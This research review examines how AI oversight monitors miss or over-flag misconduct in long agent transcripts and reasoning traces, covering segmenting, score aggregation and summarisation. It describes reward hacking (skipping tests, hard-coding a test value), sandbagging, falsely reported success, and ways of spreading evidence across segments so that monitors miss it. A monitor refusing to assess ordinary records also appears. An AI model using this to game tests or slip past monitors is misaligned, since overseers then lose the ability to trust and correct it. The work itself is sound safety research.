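Qwen2.5-1.5B answered at least 96% of questions correctly at every length from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens when the filler was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. Its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% when the filler was statements about other secret codes. Most of the drop came from statements that gave the river a second, different code. In texts of up to about 2,000 tokens, the five models were right in 97% to 100% of cases when there was no such contradiction and in 25% to 52% when there was at least one.

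Liu also measured how much attention the models paid to the correct statement. This explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much the surrounding text hurt the model, compared with 2% to 8% for length. Qwen2.5-1.5B's performance barely fell until the correct statement's share of attention dropped to about 35%, and then it fell quickly. Liu did not change the attention directly, so the result is a correlation. It also does not show that neutral text stays harmless at 800,000 tokens, where even low attention scores can add up.

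In the working-days trace, paragraphs about time zones would be neutral filler. Dozens of legitimate conditions for dates around Christmas would compete with paragraph 137, because they look much like the special case. Martin and Roger's filler fell between these two types. It came from real coding sessions, so it contained many ordinary commands similar in form to the harmful ones, but nothing that contradicted the evidence.

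After finding a passage, a monitor has to reason about it, and length may interfere with this too. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Even when a model could retrieve all the relevant information, its performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew. Performance dropped similarly when the evidence came right before the question, so the distance between them cannot fully explain the drop. The models did better when they repeated the evidence before solving the problem.

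In part of that study, the researchers hid the added text from the model's attention but left its positions in place, and performance still fell. They concluded that length alone lowers performance. Liu objects that hiding the text leaves a long gap in the positions, which never occurs in training. On the secret-code task, hiding 32,000 tokens of neutral text lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 percentage points, while the same text did not lower accuracy when the model could see it.

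The objection is weaker for reasoning tasks. On a general-knowledge exam, the same model scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of visible neutral text, and 36.0% with the same amount of blank space. Liu accepts that length may harm reasoning even if it does little harm to retrieval.

### Different monitors, different curves

The effect of length also varies between models. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025), a report from the database company Chroma, tested 18 models on simple tasks with inputs of different lengths. Performance fell as the inputs got longer, but unevenly.

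In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) found larger differences between monitors. Each monitor had to decide whether an assistant's answer had leaked another customer's data. To make this possible, Xu supplied a second run of the same request with the other customer's data changed, and a rule for comparing the two answers. Average balanced accuracy was 90% for a single exchange and 86% for sessions of 16 turns.

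Xu then varied the sessions from 2 to 64 turns, with the relevant answer in the middle. The average across the seven monitors declined smoothly, but only two of them got worse, by up to 39 points, while the other five stayed level or improved. The average therefore doesn't show how length affects a particular monitor, and a company has to test its own. The models in Xu's study were mostly older, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so the results are weak evidence about which current models would decline.

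### When harmless records look suspicious

Length can also make a monitor too suspicious. In *Paranoid Monitors*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) used a bank-transfer task from SHADE-Arena. The agent reads a user's emails to find out how much she owes her friends, then pays them. The researchers built records ranging from under 10,000 tokens to over 50,000, mostly by adding email and file searches.

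Each bad record contained one of four violations:

- a payment to an address that differed by one letter from the right one
- a payment to someone who did not hold the role the user had named
- a large forbidden payment split into several smaller ones
- a payment from a budget category that the user had ruled out.

Each record containing a violation was matched with a harmless one that was identical except for the violation. The monitors saw the agent's actions but not its private reasoning, and rated how suspicious each record was from 1 to 5.

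With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the monitor, the gap between the average scores of bad and harmless records almost disappeared in records longer than 50,000 tokens. In records longer than 30,000 tokens, ordinary monitors could even rate the harmless ones as more suspicious than the bad ones. Changing the threshold cannot fix this, because any threshold that catches the bad records also flags about as many harmless ones.

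These monitors raised false alarms, whereas Martin and Roger's overlooked harmful actions. The prompts may partly explain the difference. Martin and Roger's monitors had to give a yes-or-no verdict and rarely flagged clean transcripts, while these had a long list of warning signs and a five-point scale. A monitor that loses track of the facts may default to whichever answer its prompt favours.

Yang, Muhamed and colleagues propose separating fact-gathering from judgement. One model reads the whole record and writes a short ledger of the relevant facts, and a second model reads only the ledger and gives the suspicion score. In the longest records, this widened the gap to more than 1.5 points for most violations.

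The miss rate depends on both the gap in points and how much the scores vary. If the standard deviation is 0.5 points, a gap of 1.5 points is a separation of 3 standard deviations, and the monitor misses 25% of bad records at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the standard deviation is 1 point, the same gap is a separation of only 1.5 standard deviations, and the monitor misses 80% at the same false-alarm rate.

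### Where the ledger failed

The ledger was least successful with split payments. Ordinary monitors sometimes mistook the request to assess such payments for a request to help with money laundering. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to assess all of these records up to 40,000 tokens, and 80% to 87% of the longer ones. The ledger's neutral wording prevented these refusals, but the second model sometimes saw only a plain list of payments and did not detect anything wrong.

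The prompts suggest why this happened. For the other three violations, the first model also had to write PASS or FAIL, and the second model's instructions linked FAIL to a score of 4 or 5. For split payments, the first model only collected facts in the ledger, so the second model had to judge the record itself and had trouble doing so.

The first model was also told which kind of violation to look for, while the ordinary monitor had only general instructions. This may account for much of the improvement. In another of Xu's experiments, some assistants gave the wrong type of value for a field, such as the blood type "O+" for a delivery address. One extra sentence instructing the monitors to check whether the value suited the field raised their balanced accuracy from 59% to 84%. A company can't write such a precise instruction if it doesn't know what form misconduct will take.

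Claude 3.5 Haiku, the weakest of the seven monitors, gained little on the more complex violations even with a ledger. The split-payment records are a poor test of the effect of irrelevant text, because added material made up only about 6% of the longest ones, compared with more than half for the other violations.

### Long traces from hard problems

All these experiments used records of agents' actions or artificial texts. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides early evidence on actual reasoning traces. Its dataset, DeltaBench, contains 1,236 traces by three reasoning models on mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The traces average 4,418 tokens, and the longest has 13,246. GPT-4 divided each trace into sections, an average of 16 per trace, and human annotators with postgraduate degrees marked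 the sections that contained errors.

Each monitor had to name all the faulty sections. The researchers scored it with F1, which combines the share of faulty sections it finds with the share of its flags that are correct, and is high only when both are high. The best monitor, GPT-4 Turbo, found 57% of the faulty sections, but only 37% of its flags were correct, and its F1 was 40.8%. Current models would probably do better, and none of the errors involved misconduct, so we can't infer much from these scores about how a monitor would perform today.

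Language models acting as monitors did much worse on traces of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on traces of 1,000 to 3,000. Models that score a trace one section at a time performed more consistently across lengths, though the best of them reached only 29%.

Irrelevant text is unlikely to explain a decline at such short lengths, since even a small model could find a secret code in 32,000 tokens of neutral filler. The longer traces probably came from harder problems, and they may contain more correct steps that look wrong. F1 can also fall because a longer trace has more correct sections for the monitor to flag by mistake. DeltaBench can't separate these explanations because its traces differ in many ways at once.

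Newer studies of agents have the same weakness. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) tested whether seven models could find the one step that had caused an agent to fail. Their average accuracy fell as the records became longer, but longer records also contained more errors besides the decisive one. Failed records in one sample contained 7.6 errors on average, only one of which was decisive, and the agent later repaired many of the others. A monitor that chose at random among the visible errors would therefore also do worse on longer records.

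*AgentProcessBench* (2026) looked separately at the longest quarter of its records. On these records, monitors lost more accuracy at finding the first error than at judging individual steps. Gemini got much worse without thinking but stayed fairly stable with it, which agrees with Martin and Roger's results.

Detection can decline with length even among short records. In *StepShield* (2026), a language model scored 0.71 for early detection of misconduct in records of 3 to 8 steps and 0.47 in records of 15 to 20. Here too, the decline is more likely due to other differences between the records than to length overloading the model.

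Which records count as longer can depend on whether a study measures length in steps or characters. Kucukkurt and Elasky collected 550 harmless records to match 550 bad ones from MonitoringBench, using the same agent and tasks. The harmless records had fewer steps on average, 24 compared with 27, but about 14% more characters. One reason is that the agent opened more files in a text editor in the harmless records, which returned long outputs. The creators of the bad records had also removed redundant checks from them. A monitor could appear to detect misconduct when it is only responding to such differences in length.

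Researchers who have to use natural traces can reduce the confusion between the effects of length and problem difficulty. They can compare traces of different lengths on the same problem, or record how often the model solves each problem and compare only problems of similar difficulty. They can also test the monitor on only the faulty section and the few earlier steps it depends on.

### How much of the record a monitor needs

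If long records cause misses, showing the monitor less of each one might help. In *StepShield*, a monitor given the five preceding steps detected 62% of cases, while one given everything before the current step detected 60%. Their early-detection scores were 0.59 and 0.55. These differences are small, and no record had more than 20 steps. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) also reports that a Claude Sonnet judge became worse at recognising agents that falsely reported success when it was given more context.

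But some misconduct is visible only across many steps. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes conversations in which a user divides a harmful goal into 3 to 13 smaller requests. At a false-alarm rate of at most 10%, a monitor given the whole conversation so far detected 94% of the harmful cases, while one given only the agent's current message detected 78%. Detection could also fall for paragraph 137 if the monitor did not have the user's tests as well.

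Giving a monitor only the suspicious passages is a compromise between giving it the whole record and giving it only the latest step, but the selection can also fail. *Back to Basics* tested six inexpensive monitors that first extracted relevant passages and then judged them. Claude Opus 5 sorted 1,200 of the monitors' misses by cause.

| What went wrong | Misses |
|---|---|
| The monitor overlooked the harmful action | 621 |
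| It found only part of the misconduct | 34 |
| It described the action but accepted a harmless explanation | 273 |
| It recognised the misconduct but gave too low a score | 272 |

In about half of the misses, the monitors noticed nothing, even though the extraction step was meant to find incriminating passages. The other half would probably have remained even if the records had been much shorter. Giving the monitors hints from software that analyses an agent's actions corrected 24% of the overlooked cases and almost as many of the excused ones. With the hints, the monitors overlooked far fewer actions, and most of the remaining misses were cases they had excused or scored too low.

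These records were also short. In Kucukkurt and Elasky's sample, a bad record from MonitoringBench has about 27,500 characters, or roughly 7,000 tokens. So a monitor can miss a harmful action even when no extra text has been added to hide it. A further question is how errors add up when a monitor reads a long trace in segments.

### The missing experiment on reasoning traces

Few studies have varied the length of the reasoning while keeping the evidence and the task the same. The largest effects come from agent transcripts that are hundreds of thousands of tokens long. The best-known results for reasoning traces come from texts of a few thousand tokens, where length and difficulty change together.

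We can't assume that results for one kind of text hold for the other. A command in an agent's record has an effect that the monitor can recognise, such as disabling a firewall, whereas an incriminating sentence in a trace may be a plan that the model later drops. Reasoning traces are also very repetitive. He and colleagues found that 27% of the sections in their traces were redundant, and that about two thirds of the passages in which a model reconsidered its work did not help it reach the right answer. If Liu's results carry over to monitors, such repeated and half-withdrawn statements could hide evidence better than the same amount of unrelated text. But a model may also state its plan several times, which gives the monitor more chances to notice it.

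A direct test could start with the working-days trace. Researchers would keep paragraph 137 and the task unchanged, and extend the trace from 200 paragraphs to 2,000 and then 20,000. The added paragraphs should come from honest attempts at the same task in one version and from unrelated reasoning in another. The researchers would also move paragraph 137 to the beginning, middle and end of the trace.

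Each of these traces needs a matching harmless version without the special case, because added text alone can change how suspicious a monitor rates a trace, as the irrelevant statements did in Tu and colleagues' experiment. Without the harmless versions, a monitor that rated all long traces as more suspicious would seem better at detecting misconduct.

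## Reading a long trace in pieces and how the errors add up

A monitor that overlooks paragraph 137 in a long trace may still catch it in a short one. An obvious remedy is to cut the trace up:

1. Divide the trace into n segments.
2. Give the monitor the task and one segment at a time, and record a suspicion score for each.
3. Take the highest of the n scores.
4. Raise an alarm if it is above the threshold.

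Splitting the 200-paragraph working-days trace every four paragraphs gives 50 segments, and paragraph 137 is the first paragraph of the 35th. A 2,000-paragraph trace gives 500 segments. Each segment contains too little irrelevant text to hide the evidence. But the monitor now gives 50 or 500 verdicts on a trace instead of one, and each verdict on a harmless segment can be a false alarm.

### More segments, more false alarms

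Let α be the false-alarm rate for one segment. A harmless trace passes only if all its segments pass. If the monitor's errors on different segments are independent, this happens with probability (1 − α)ⁿ, so

false-alarm rate for the whole trace = 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ.

A rate of 1% per segment becomes 39.5% for a trace of 50 segments and 99.3% for one of 500.

To prevent this, the developer has to raise the threshold. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable false alarm rate for the whole trace by the number of segments. If the acceptable rate for the trace is 1%, each of 50 segments may have a rate of 0.02%. This works even if the errors are not independent, because the chance of at least one false alarm is never greater than the sum of the chances for each segment. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) applies the same correction to a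 detector that repeatedly checks an image generator as it turns noise into a picture.

A higher threshold means more misses. Suppose one segment of the trace is bad, and scores for bad and harmless segments follow normal curves with means 3 standard deviations apart. In the table, the false alarm rate for the whole trace is held at 1%, and a bad trace counts as caught only if the bad segment itself raises the alarm.

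| Segments | False alarms allowed per segment | Threshold, in standard deviations | Misses at a separation of 3 | Separation needed for 25% misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.33 | 25% | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 3.09 | 54% | 3.8 |
| 50 | 0.02% | 3.54 | 71% | 4.2 |
| 500 | 0.002% | 4.11 | 87% | 4.8 |
| 5,000 | 0.0002% | 4.61 | 95% | 5.3 |

In a harmless trace of 500 segments, the highest score is typically about 3 standard deviations above the average. An average bad segment scores no higher than that, so the threshold has to be well above the average bad segment's score.

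The required separation in the last column grows slowly, rising by only half a standard deviation from 500 segments to 5,000. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) studies how to detect a few raised values among many ordinary ones, and gives √(2 ln n) as the approximate threshold for the highest of n scores when n is large. This is 2.8 for 50 segments, 3.5 for 500 and 4.1 for 5,000. At these lengths the formula is too low for a false-alarm rate of 1%, but it correctly shows the slow growth.

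Reading in pieces therefore helps only if it improves the separation by more than it raises the threshold, which is 1.2 standard deviations for 50 segments and 1.8 for 500. If irrelevant text reduces a monitor's separation from 3 to 1 when it reads a 500-segment trace in one go, the monitor misses 91% of bad traces. Reading the segments one by one restores the separation to 3, but the monitor still misses 87%.

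Longer segments would allow a lower threshold, but each would contain more irrelevant text. The best length depends on how quickly the particular monitor gets worse as the text grows, so a developer has to find it by testing.

### Repeated evidence and thin evidence

If a model states its plan in ten of the 500 segments, the monitor has ten chances to catch it. The monitor has about an 87% chance of missing the plan in any one of those segments, but if its errors are independent, it has only a 24% chance of missing it in all ten.

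Other evidence is too weak to raise an alarm in any one segment. An agent might show slightly too much interest in the test files in a hundred different places. Here it can be better to add the scores than to take the highest. Measured from the harmless average, the sum of n independent harmless scores has a standard deviation of √n. If k segments are bad and each scores d standard deviations higher on average, then

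separation of the sums = k × d / √n.

The next table compares the two rules for 500 segments, again with 1% false alarms for the whole trace.

| Bad segments | Separation of each | Misses with the highest score | Misses with the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 87% | 99% |
| 10 | 3 | 24% | 84% |
| 22 | 2 | 68% | 64% |
| 100 | 0.7 | 97% | 21% |

The sum of the scores doesn't reveal a single strong passage, because the random variation of the other 499 scores outweighs it. Checking each score separately works poorly for a hundred weak passages, because hardly any of them reaches the threshold of 4.11.

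*Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2010) compares the highest score with the sum of the squared scores, which also counts unusually low values as evidence. With p measurements and a single real effect, the highest-score rule needs an effect of about √(2 ln p) standard deviations, while the sum needs about p^(1/4). For 20,000 measurements, these thresholds are about 4.5 and 11.9. The sum is close to the best possible rule when there are at least about √p effects, and the highest score is close to the best when there are fewer than about p^(1/4). For 500 segments, that means at least about 22 effects for the sum and fewer than about 5 for the highest score.

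Between the two limits, a third rule, the statistician John Tukey's "higher criticism", does better. It compares the number of significant results with the number expected by chance, and treats a large excess as evidence of a real effect. Tukey introduced it to his students with a story about a young psychologist who runs 250 tests and is proud to find 11 significant results at the 5% level. A senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5.

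A monitor can do the same with segments. In the third row of the table, a harmless trace has on average about 3 segments that score above 2.5 standard deviations, while a bad trace has about 10. If the monitor raises an alarm at nine or more such segments, its false-alarm rate is about 0.5% and it misses about a third of bad traces. The other two rules each miss about two thirds.

The cut-off of 2.5 works here because we know how strong the evidence is. A developer usually doesn't, so Donoho and Jin calculate the excess at many cut-offs, adjust each for its chance variation, and use the largest. They proved that with independent normal scores and a very large n, this method succeeds almost wherever any rule could, without knowing how many effects there are or how large they are. If the effects are too few and too weak, every rule fails. With a few hundred segments, these results are only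 a rough guide.

*Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2014) reviews uses of the method in genetics, where many genes may each contribute slightly to a disease. The method can establish that some of the genes matter without identifying which ones. This is a drawback for monitoring, because a human reviewer wants to see the incriminating passage. Of the ten or so high-scoring segments in the example, about three are harmless, and the alarm doesn't show which ones.

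### Errors that go together

All these figures assume that errors are independent, which is rarely realistic. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for deciding when to stop an agent that is going wrong, notes that the scores of successive steps generally depend on each other.

This can make false alarms much rarer than the formula predicts. Suppose that 5% of harmless traces are about computer security, and that the monitor flags 20% of the segments in those traces and none in any others. Its average false-alarm rate is 1% per segment. For traces of 500 segments, the formula predicts false alarms on 99.3% of harmless traces, but the real figure is 5%. A developer who trusted the formula would set the threshold far too high and miss bad traces that a lower threshold would catch.

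Dependence between errors can also cause misses. If a monitor accepts the assistant's excuse for the special case once, it will probably accept it again in the nine other segments that repeat it, so the miss rate stays near 87% instead of falling to 24%.

Sums are especially sensitive to errors that segments share, because errors that hardly matter for one segment add up over hundreds, whereas independent errors largely cancel out. Suppose the monitor gives slightly higher scores to all segments of some traces, perhaps because the model writes in an anxious style. If this produces a correlation of just 0.01 between the scores of any two segments, the standard deviation of the sum of 500 scores rises from 22 to 55. In the last row of the table, the sum would then miss 85% of bad traces instead of 21%.

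Developers can avoid the independence formula by setting the threshold on whole traces. They take a set of harmless traces, record the highest segment score in each, and choose a threshold that few of these scores exceed. Sadhuka and colleagues show that a developer needs at least 299 harmless traces to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate for whole traces is at most 1%. With exactly 299, the threshold has to be the highest score in the set.

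The harmless traces have to resemble the ones the monitor will read, including in length. If errors are independent across segments, a threshold that gives false alarms on 1% of 50-segment traces will give them on almost 10% of 500-segment traces. A developer could set a separate threshold for each range of lengths, but the higher threshold for long traces would make misconduct in them easier to miss.

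The *E-valuator* method also accumulates evidence. After each step, it estimates the probability of the scores so far in a run that fails, divided by their probability in a run that succeeds. If these ratios were exactly right, an alarm at a ratio of 100 would keep the false-alarm rate at or below 1%, however long the run lasted. Seven steps that each double the ratio would trigger the alarm, since 2⁷ is 128. Steps that look sound lower the ratio, so weak evidence of failure late in a long run may first have to offset earlier decreases. In practice, the ratios are estimated from a few hundred labelled runs, so the researchers still use whole successful runs to set the alarm threshold.

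This extra machinery may not be necessary. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a single threshold for all steps, also set on whole sequences. In one test, on step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, a sequence counted as bad if its final answer was wrong. The single threshold kept false alarms under control, was competitive at catching wrong solutions, and raised its alarms earlier, after about half the steps on average.

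The quality of the scores made a larger difference. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, monitors caught more than 90% of a small Mistral model's wrong solutions when they used a model trained to judge mathematical steps, but about half when they used Mistral's own confidence in its words. *CURA* (2026) tracks accumulated risk in agents that operate a computer. The fifth of runs with the highest overall risk contained 52% of the failures, so nearly half were in runs it rated less risky.

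### Twenty messages at a time

A small experiment compared reading transcripts whole with reading them in pieces. It used 553 transcripts of up to 150,000 tokens from MALT, METR's collection of agent transcripts. Of these, 293 were harmless. In the rest, the agent was sandbagging, which means performing worse than it could, or behaving in a related way. GPT-4.1 mini scored each whole transcript from 0 to 100. It also scored each transcript in segments of 20 messages, and the highest segment score became the transcript's score. The threshold for flagging a transcript was 50 in both cases.

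| What the agent did | Whole-transcript misses that the segments recovered |
|---|---|
| Solved only part of the problem | about 93% |
| Pretended to be a weaker model | about 86% |
| Refused to do the work | about 45% |
| Sabotaged the task | a few |
| Reasoned about unnecessary aspects of the task (53 transcripts) | none |
| Gave up although it could have continued (17 transcripts) | none |

Reading in pieces did at least as well as reading the whole on all but one of the transcripts. GPT-4.1 mini can take in a million tokens, and in OpenAI's tests it found planted facts anywhere in a text of that length. The whole transcripts were well within that limit, but evidently that wasn't enough for the model to judge them well. Perhaps the telling messages came close together, so that a segment contained most of the evidence and little else.

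The segments also produced no false alarms on the 293 harmless transcripts, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 1%. False alarms didn't accumulate as expected, probably because the monitor gave most texts a score near 0 or near 100. If harmless segments almost always score near 0, even a large number of them will rarely produce a score above 50. The normal curves in the calculations above describe such a monitor poorly.

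Both methods missed all 70 transcripts in the last two categories. The monitor scored them near 0, so a moderately lower threshold would not have caught them. Human reviewers had checked the labels, so the monitor probably picked up the behaviour but did not classify it as misbehaviour.

The experiment has some weaknesses as a test of splitting. The piecewise monitor used several calls per transcript and kept the highest score. A monitor that read the whole transcript as many times and kept its highest score might also have caught more, but the experiment didn't test this. The gains also appeared on shorter transcripts, so they may not be due to length alone.

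Most of the behaviour was artificial too. In the category with the best result, 93%, the prompt had told the agent to leave part of the problem unsolved so that the user could learn from it, and the experimenters removed this instruction before the monitor read the transcript. The monitor could therefore detect incomplete work in a segment, but the agent had a legitimate reason for leaving it incomplete.

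### One step at a time

Yeadon and colleagues tested a more extreme version on their physics traces. For each step in turn, the monitor read the problem and the solution up to that step, and judged only whether that step introduced the first error. If it flagged any step, the whole trace counted as flagged. The table compares the eight monitors' average results on this step-by-step test with their results on complete traces, both without a reference answer.

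| | Complete trace | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.637 | 0.614 |
| Flawed traces missed | 38% | 42% |
| First error located exactly | 26% | 20% |

The monitors did slightly worse on all three measures when they read step by step. They flagged about 35% of error-free traces in both conditions, judging by the averages that Yeadon and colleagues report, although Yeadon and colleagues warn that false alarms accumulate with the number of steps. DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged 92% of error-free traces when it read them whole and 82% when it read step by step. The monitors must have applied a much higher threshold to a single step than to a whole solution, which would help explain the additional misses.

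Another likely cause is the prompt, which told the monitor to assume that the earlier steps had already been checked. Suppose step 3 contains a wrong factor that becomes apparent only in step 7, when the units don't match. The monitor has no reason to flag step 3 when it first reads it, and by step 7 it may not trace the mismatch back to that step. A monitor that reads the complete trace can go back to step 3.

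The condition also hid the trace's conclusion, which monitors may use as a clue. Because several things changed at once, the results can't show how much harm came from splitting the trace into steps. They are still relevant to any monitor that has to intervene before the model finishes, since it won't see the conclusion either.

Even the best monitor, Fable 5, would have trouble with longer traces. In the step-by-step condition, it flagged only 3.3% of the error-free traces. The flawed traces with correct answers had a median of ten steps. If the error-free traces were about as long, and false alarms were independent across steps, its false-alarm rate was about 0.3% per step. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 81% of error-free traces with 500 steps.

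### Evidence that no segment contains

Splitting fails completely when the parts are harmless and only their combination is bad. Suppose the assistant in the working-days example spreads its trick across three segments. In the tenth, it notes that the second test expects 7. In the 23rd, it adds a table of stored results to make the function faster. In the 35th, it enters 7 in the table for the period that begins on 23 December. Programmers do each of these things for good reasons, so only a reader who connects the stored 7 with the test can see the trick.

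None of the rules for combining scores can fix this. If all three segments score the same as harmless ones, neither the highest score nor the sum is higher than usual. The monitor has to combine the content of the segments before it judges them.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* tested a method that does this, called extract-and-evaluate, on its conversations with divided requests. One model reads the conversation so far and quotes the relevant passages. A second model reads the quotes together and assigns the suspicion score. With false alarms again limited to 10%, the method detected 93% of the harmful conversations, almost as many as the monitor given the whole conversation and far more than the one given only the agent's current message.

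The benchmark also recorded when each monitor first raised an alarm. An alarm counted as well timed if it came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful goal. Extract-and-evaluate did best, but its alarms were well timed in only about half of the harmful conversations. Most of the badly timed alarms came too early, often at preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Some of the 93% may therefore be lucky detections, in which the monitor raised an alarm before it had good evidence.

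The extracting model still has to read the whole record, so it may overlook passages in a very long one. Anthropic avoids this in its method for detecting misuse of Claude's ability to operate a computer. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how a model first condenses each interaction, which can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, to a few hundred. A model then reads up to hundreds of these summaries together, describes the overall pattern of use, and cites examples that a human can check. In the paper's example, one request to click a button on a website could be an ordinary test, but a long series could be a scheme to defraud advertisers. A single score for each interaction would lose the information needed to recognise the pattern.

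For a reasoning trace, the same procedure would summarise each segment and then judge the summaries together, so the verdict would depend on what the summaries retain. When members of Anthropic's safeguards team compared summaries with the original interactions, they judged 98% of the summaries sufficiently complete. If evidence is spread over seven segments and each summary independently has a 2% chance of omitting its part, all seven parts survive in 87% of cases. The real losses could be greater, because a summariser is likely to leave out details that look harmless on their own.

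## How much a stronger monitor helps

If a monitor overlooks a passage, misreads it or leaves it out of a summary, a stronger one might do better. A monitor can be stronger in several ways, which differ in cost.

| What is stronger | What it costs |
|---|---|
| A more capable model | A higher price for every trace it reads |
| More thinking per trace | More text to generate and a longer wait for the verdict |
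| Better instructions | Work by someone who knows what to look for, but little per trace |
| A human expert | Up to several hours per trace |

A company that monitors every trace incurs most of these costs each time. Howe and Carroll found that their larger monitor mostly resisted motivated reasoning, but they write that using a larger model with reasoning as the monitor is not computationally feasible at scale. OpenAI later reported in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it monitors all external use in which the model calls tools, at "significant compute cost".

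### Eight monitors on the same physics traces

The monitors Yeadon and colleagues chose for their physics traces ranged from fairly weak models to some of the strongest of 2026. The table shows how each did without a reference answer.

| Monitor | All traces flagged | Detection rate | Sound traces passed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 94.5% | 97.2% | 7.8% | 0.525 |
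| Qwen3-32B | 64.6% | 67.6% | 38.0% | 0.528 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 30.0% | 34.3% | 73.6% | 0.540 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.4% | 64.8% | 54.3% | 0.595 |
| Grok 4.3 | 28.3% | 42.6% | 83.7% | 0.632 |
| Kimi K3 | 23.2% | 38.9% | 89.9% | 0.644 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.7% | 76.9% | 82.2% | 0.795 |
| Fable 5 | 35.0% | 72.6% | 96.1% | 0.844 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest detection rate, catching 97% of the flawed traces, but only because it flagged nearly everything, including 92% of the sound ones. A monitor that flagged 94.5% of traces at random would catch about 94.5% of the flawed ones. A different threshold would not have helped, because DeepSeek's confidence in its verdicts had an AUC of 0.47, slightly below chance.

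The two best monitors also need a fair comparison. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught more flawed traces than Fable 5, but it raised false alarms on 18% of the sound traces, compared with 4% for Fable 5. We can put them on the same scale by assuming normal curves again. The separation is then

d′ = z(detection rate) + z(share of sound traces passed),

where z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve that has the share p below it. This gives about 2.4 for Fable 5 and 1.7 for Gemini. If Gemini raised its threshold until it had Fable 5's false-alarm rate, it would miss about 54% of the flawed traces, twice as many as Fable 5. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, Fable 5 would miss about half and Gemini about three quarters. Even the best of the eight therefore falls short of the separation of 3 that a single verdict needs to miss only a quarter at that rate, and a trace read in 50 segments needs 4.2.

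The number of parameters is a poor guide to a monitor's strength. Qwen2.5-72B is more than twice the size of Qwen3-32B, but both scored close to chance. Settings matter too. The researchers ran Kimi K3 with little thinking to save money, so its score probably understates what it can do.

Label noise may also lower the best scores. In a pilot study, pairs of annotators agreed only 86% of the time on whether a trace contained an error. The final labels went through more checks, but a perfect monitor might still disagree with some of them. Even the two top-ranked monitors missed most errors when the prompt endorsed a wrong answer.

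### How a weaker model can catch a stronger one

The physics results suggest that a weak monitor is nearly useless, but an earlier experiment on coding tasks suggests the opposite. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes using GPT-4o to monitor a model that OpenAI was then training. That model was better at hard reasoning than o3-mini, which was itself stronger than GPT-4o.

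The model had to add features to software so that all tests passed. During training it discovered two tricks that worked on nearly every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip them. The researchers could find both tricks afterwards with a simple text search, which gave them labels to measure the monitor against.

| | GPT-4o saw only actions and outputs | GPT-4o also saw the trace |
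|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, early exit | 40% | 93% |
| Detection rate, skipped tests | 80% | 97% |
| Detection rate, both tricks | 60% | 95% |
| Flags that matched one of the tricks | 81% | 77% |

GPT-4o-mini, an even weaker model, also caught some of the cheating. The monitor flagged the skipped tests before the researchers noticed them, and it found rarer tricks, such as reading the expected values out of the test files.

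The result doesn't include a false-alarm rate. The last row depends on how common the tricks were, and it counts a correct flag for any other kind of cheating as an error. If half the runs had used one of the two tricks, 77% would mean a false-alarm rate of at most 28%. The true rate could be far lower, but a company with few bad traces would need to know what it is.

GPT-4o could do this because the model it monitored often wrote down what it intended. In one trace, that model noted that the tests checked only one function, that a real solution would be hard, and that it could "fudge" the result by making the function always return true. A monitor can recognise this as cheating without being able to write the real solution. But to find the error in a physics derivation, it has to know the physics and check each step, which can be nearly as hard as solving the problem.

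The same is true of the working-days example. A weak monitor should be able to catch the assistant if it writes that it will return 7 for these two dates just to pass the test, but if it presents the same line as a rule about English public holidays, the monitor has to work out whether the rule is correct. How hard the misconduct is to catch depends on how openly the model describes it, as well as on how hard the task is.

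In another experiment, Baker and colleagues let a less advanced model edit its own tests and had GPT-4o read only the trace. As the model trained, it came to state its cheating more openly, so the detection rate rose towards 100% even though GPT-4o did not change. A detection rate of 95% therefore applies to a monitor paired with a particular model, and the same monitor may do much worse with a model that writes less openly.

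### What a weak model can use in a strong model's trace

A weak monitor can partly follow ordinary traces, which are harder to understand than open confessions but easier than advanced physics. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) measures how useful such traces are to weak models. It uses about 84,000 traces from 12 open reasoning models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from a law school admission test.

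One study took traces that led to a correct answer, cut them off at many points, and had a small model finish each one. A trace's usefulness score was how often the small model reached the right answer, averaged over all the cut-off points. More accurate models tended to write less useful traces, with a rank correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy, 81%, but ranked 11th out of 12 for usefulness. There were clear exceptions, such as Kimi K2 Thinking, which was among the most accurate models and ranked first for usefulness.

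Small monitors then judged whether traces were correct. Some of the wrong traces had occurred naturally, and others contained an error that a larger model had inserted. For mathematics with inserted errors, when a model's traces were more useful, the monitor's flags were right more often (a rank correlation of 0.90 for Phi-3-Mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters) and the monitor found more of the errors.

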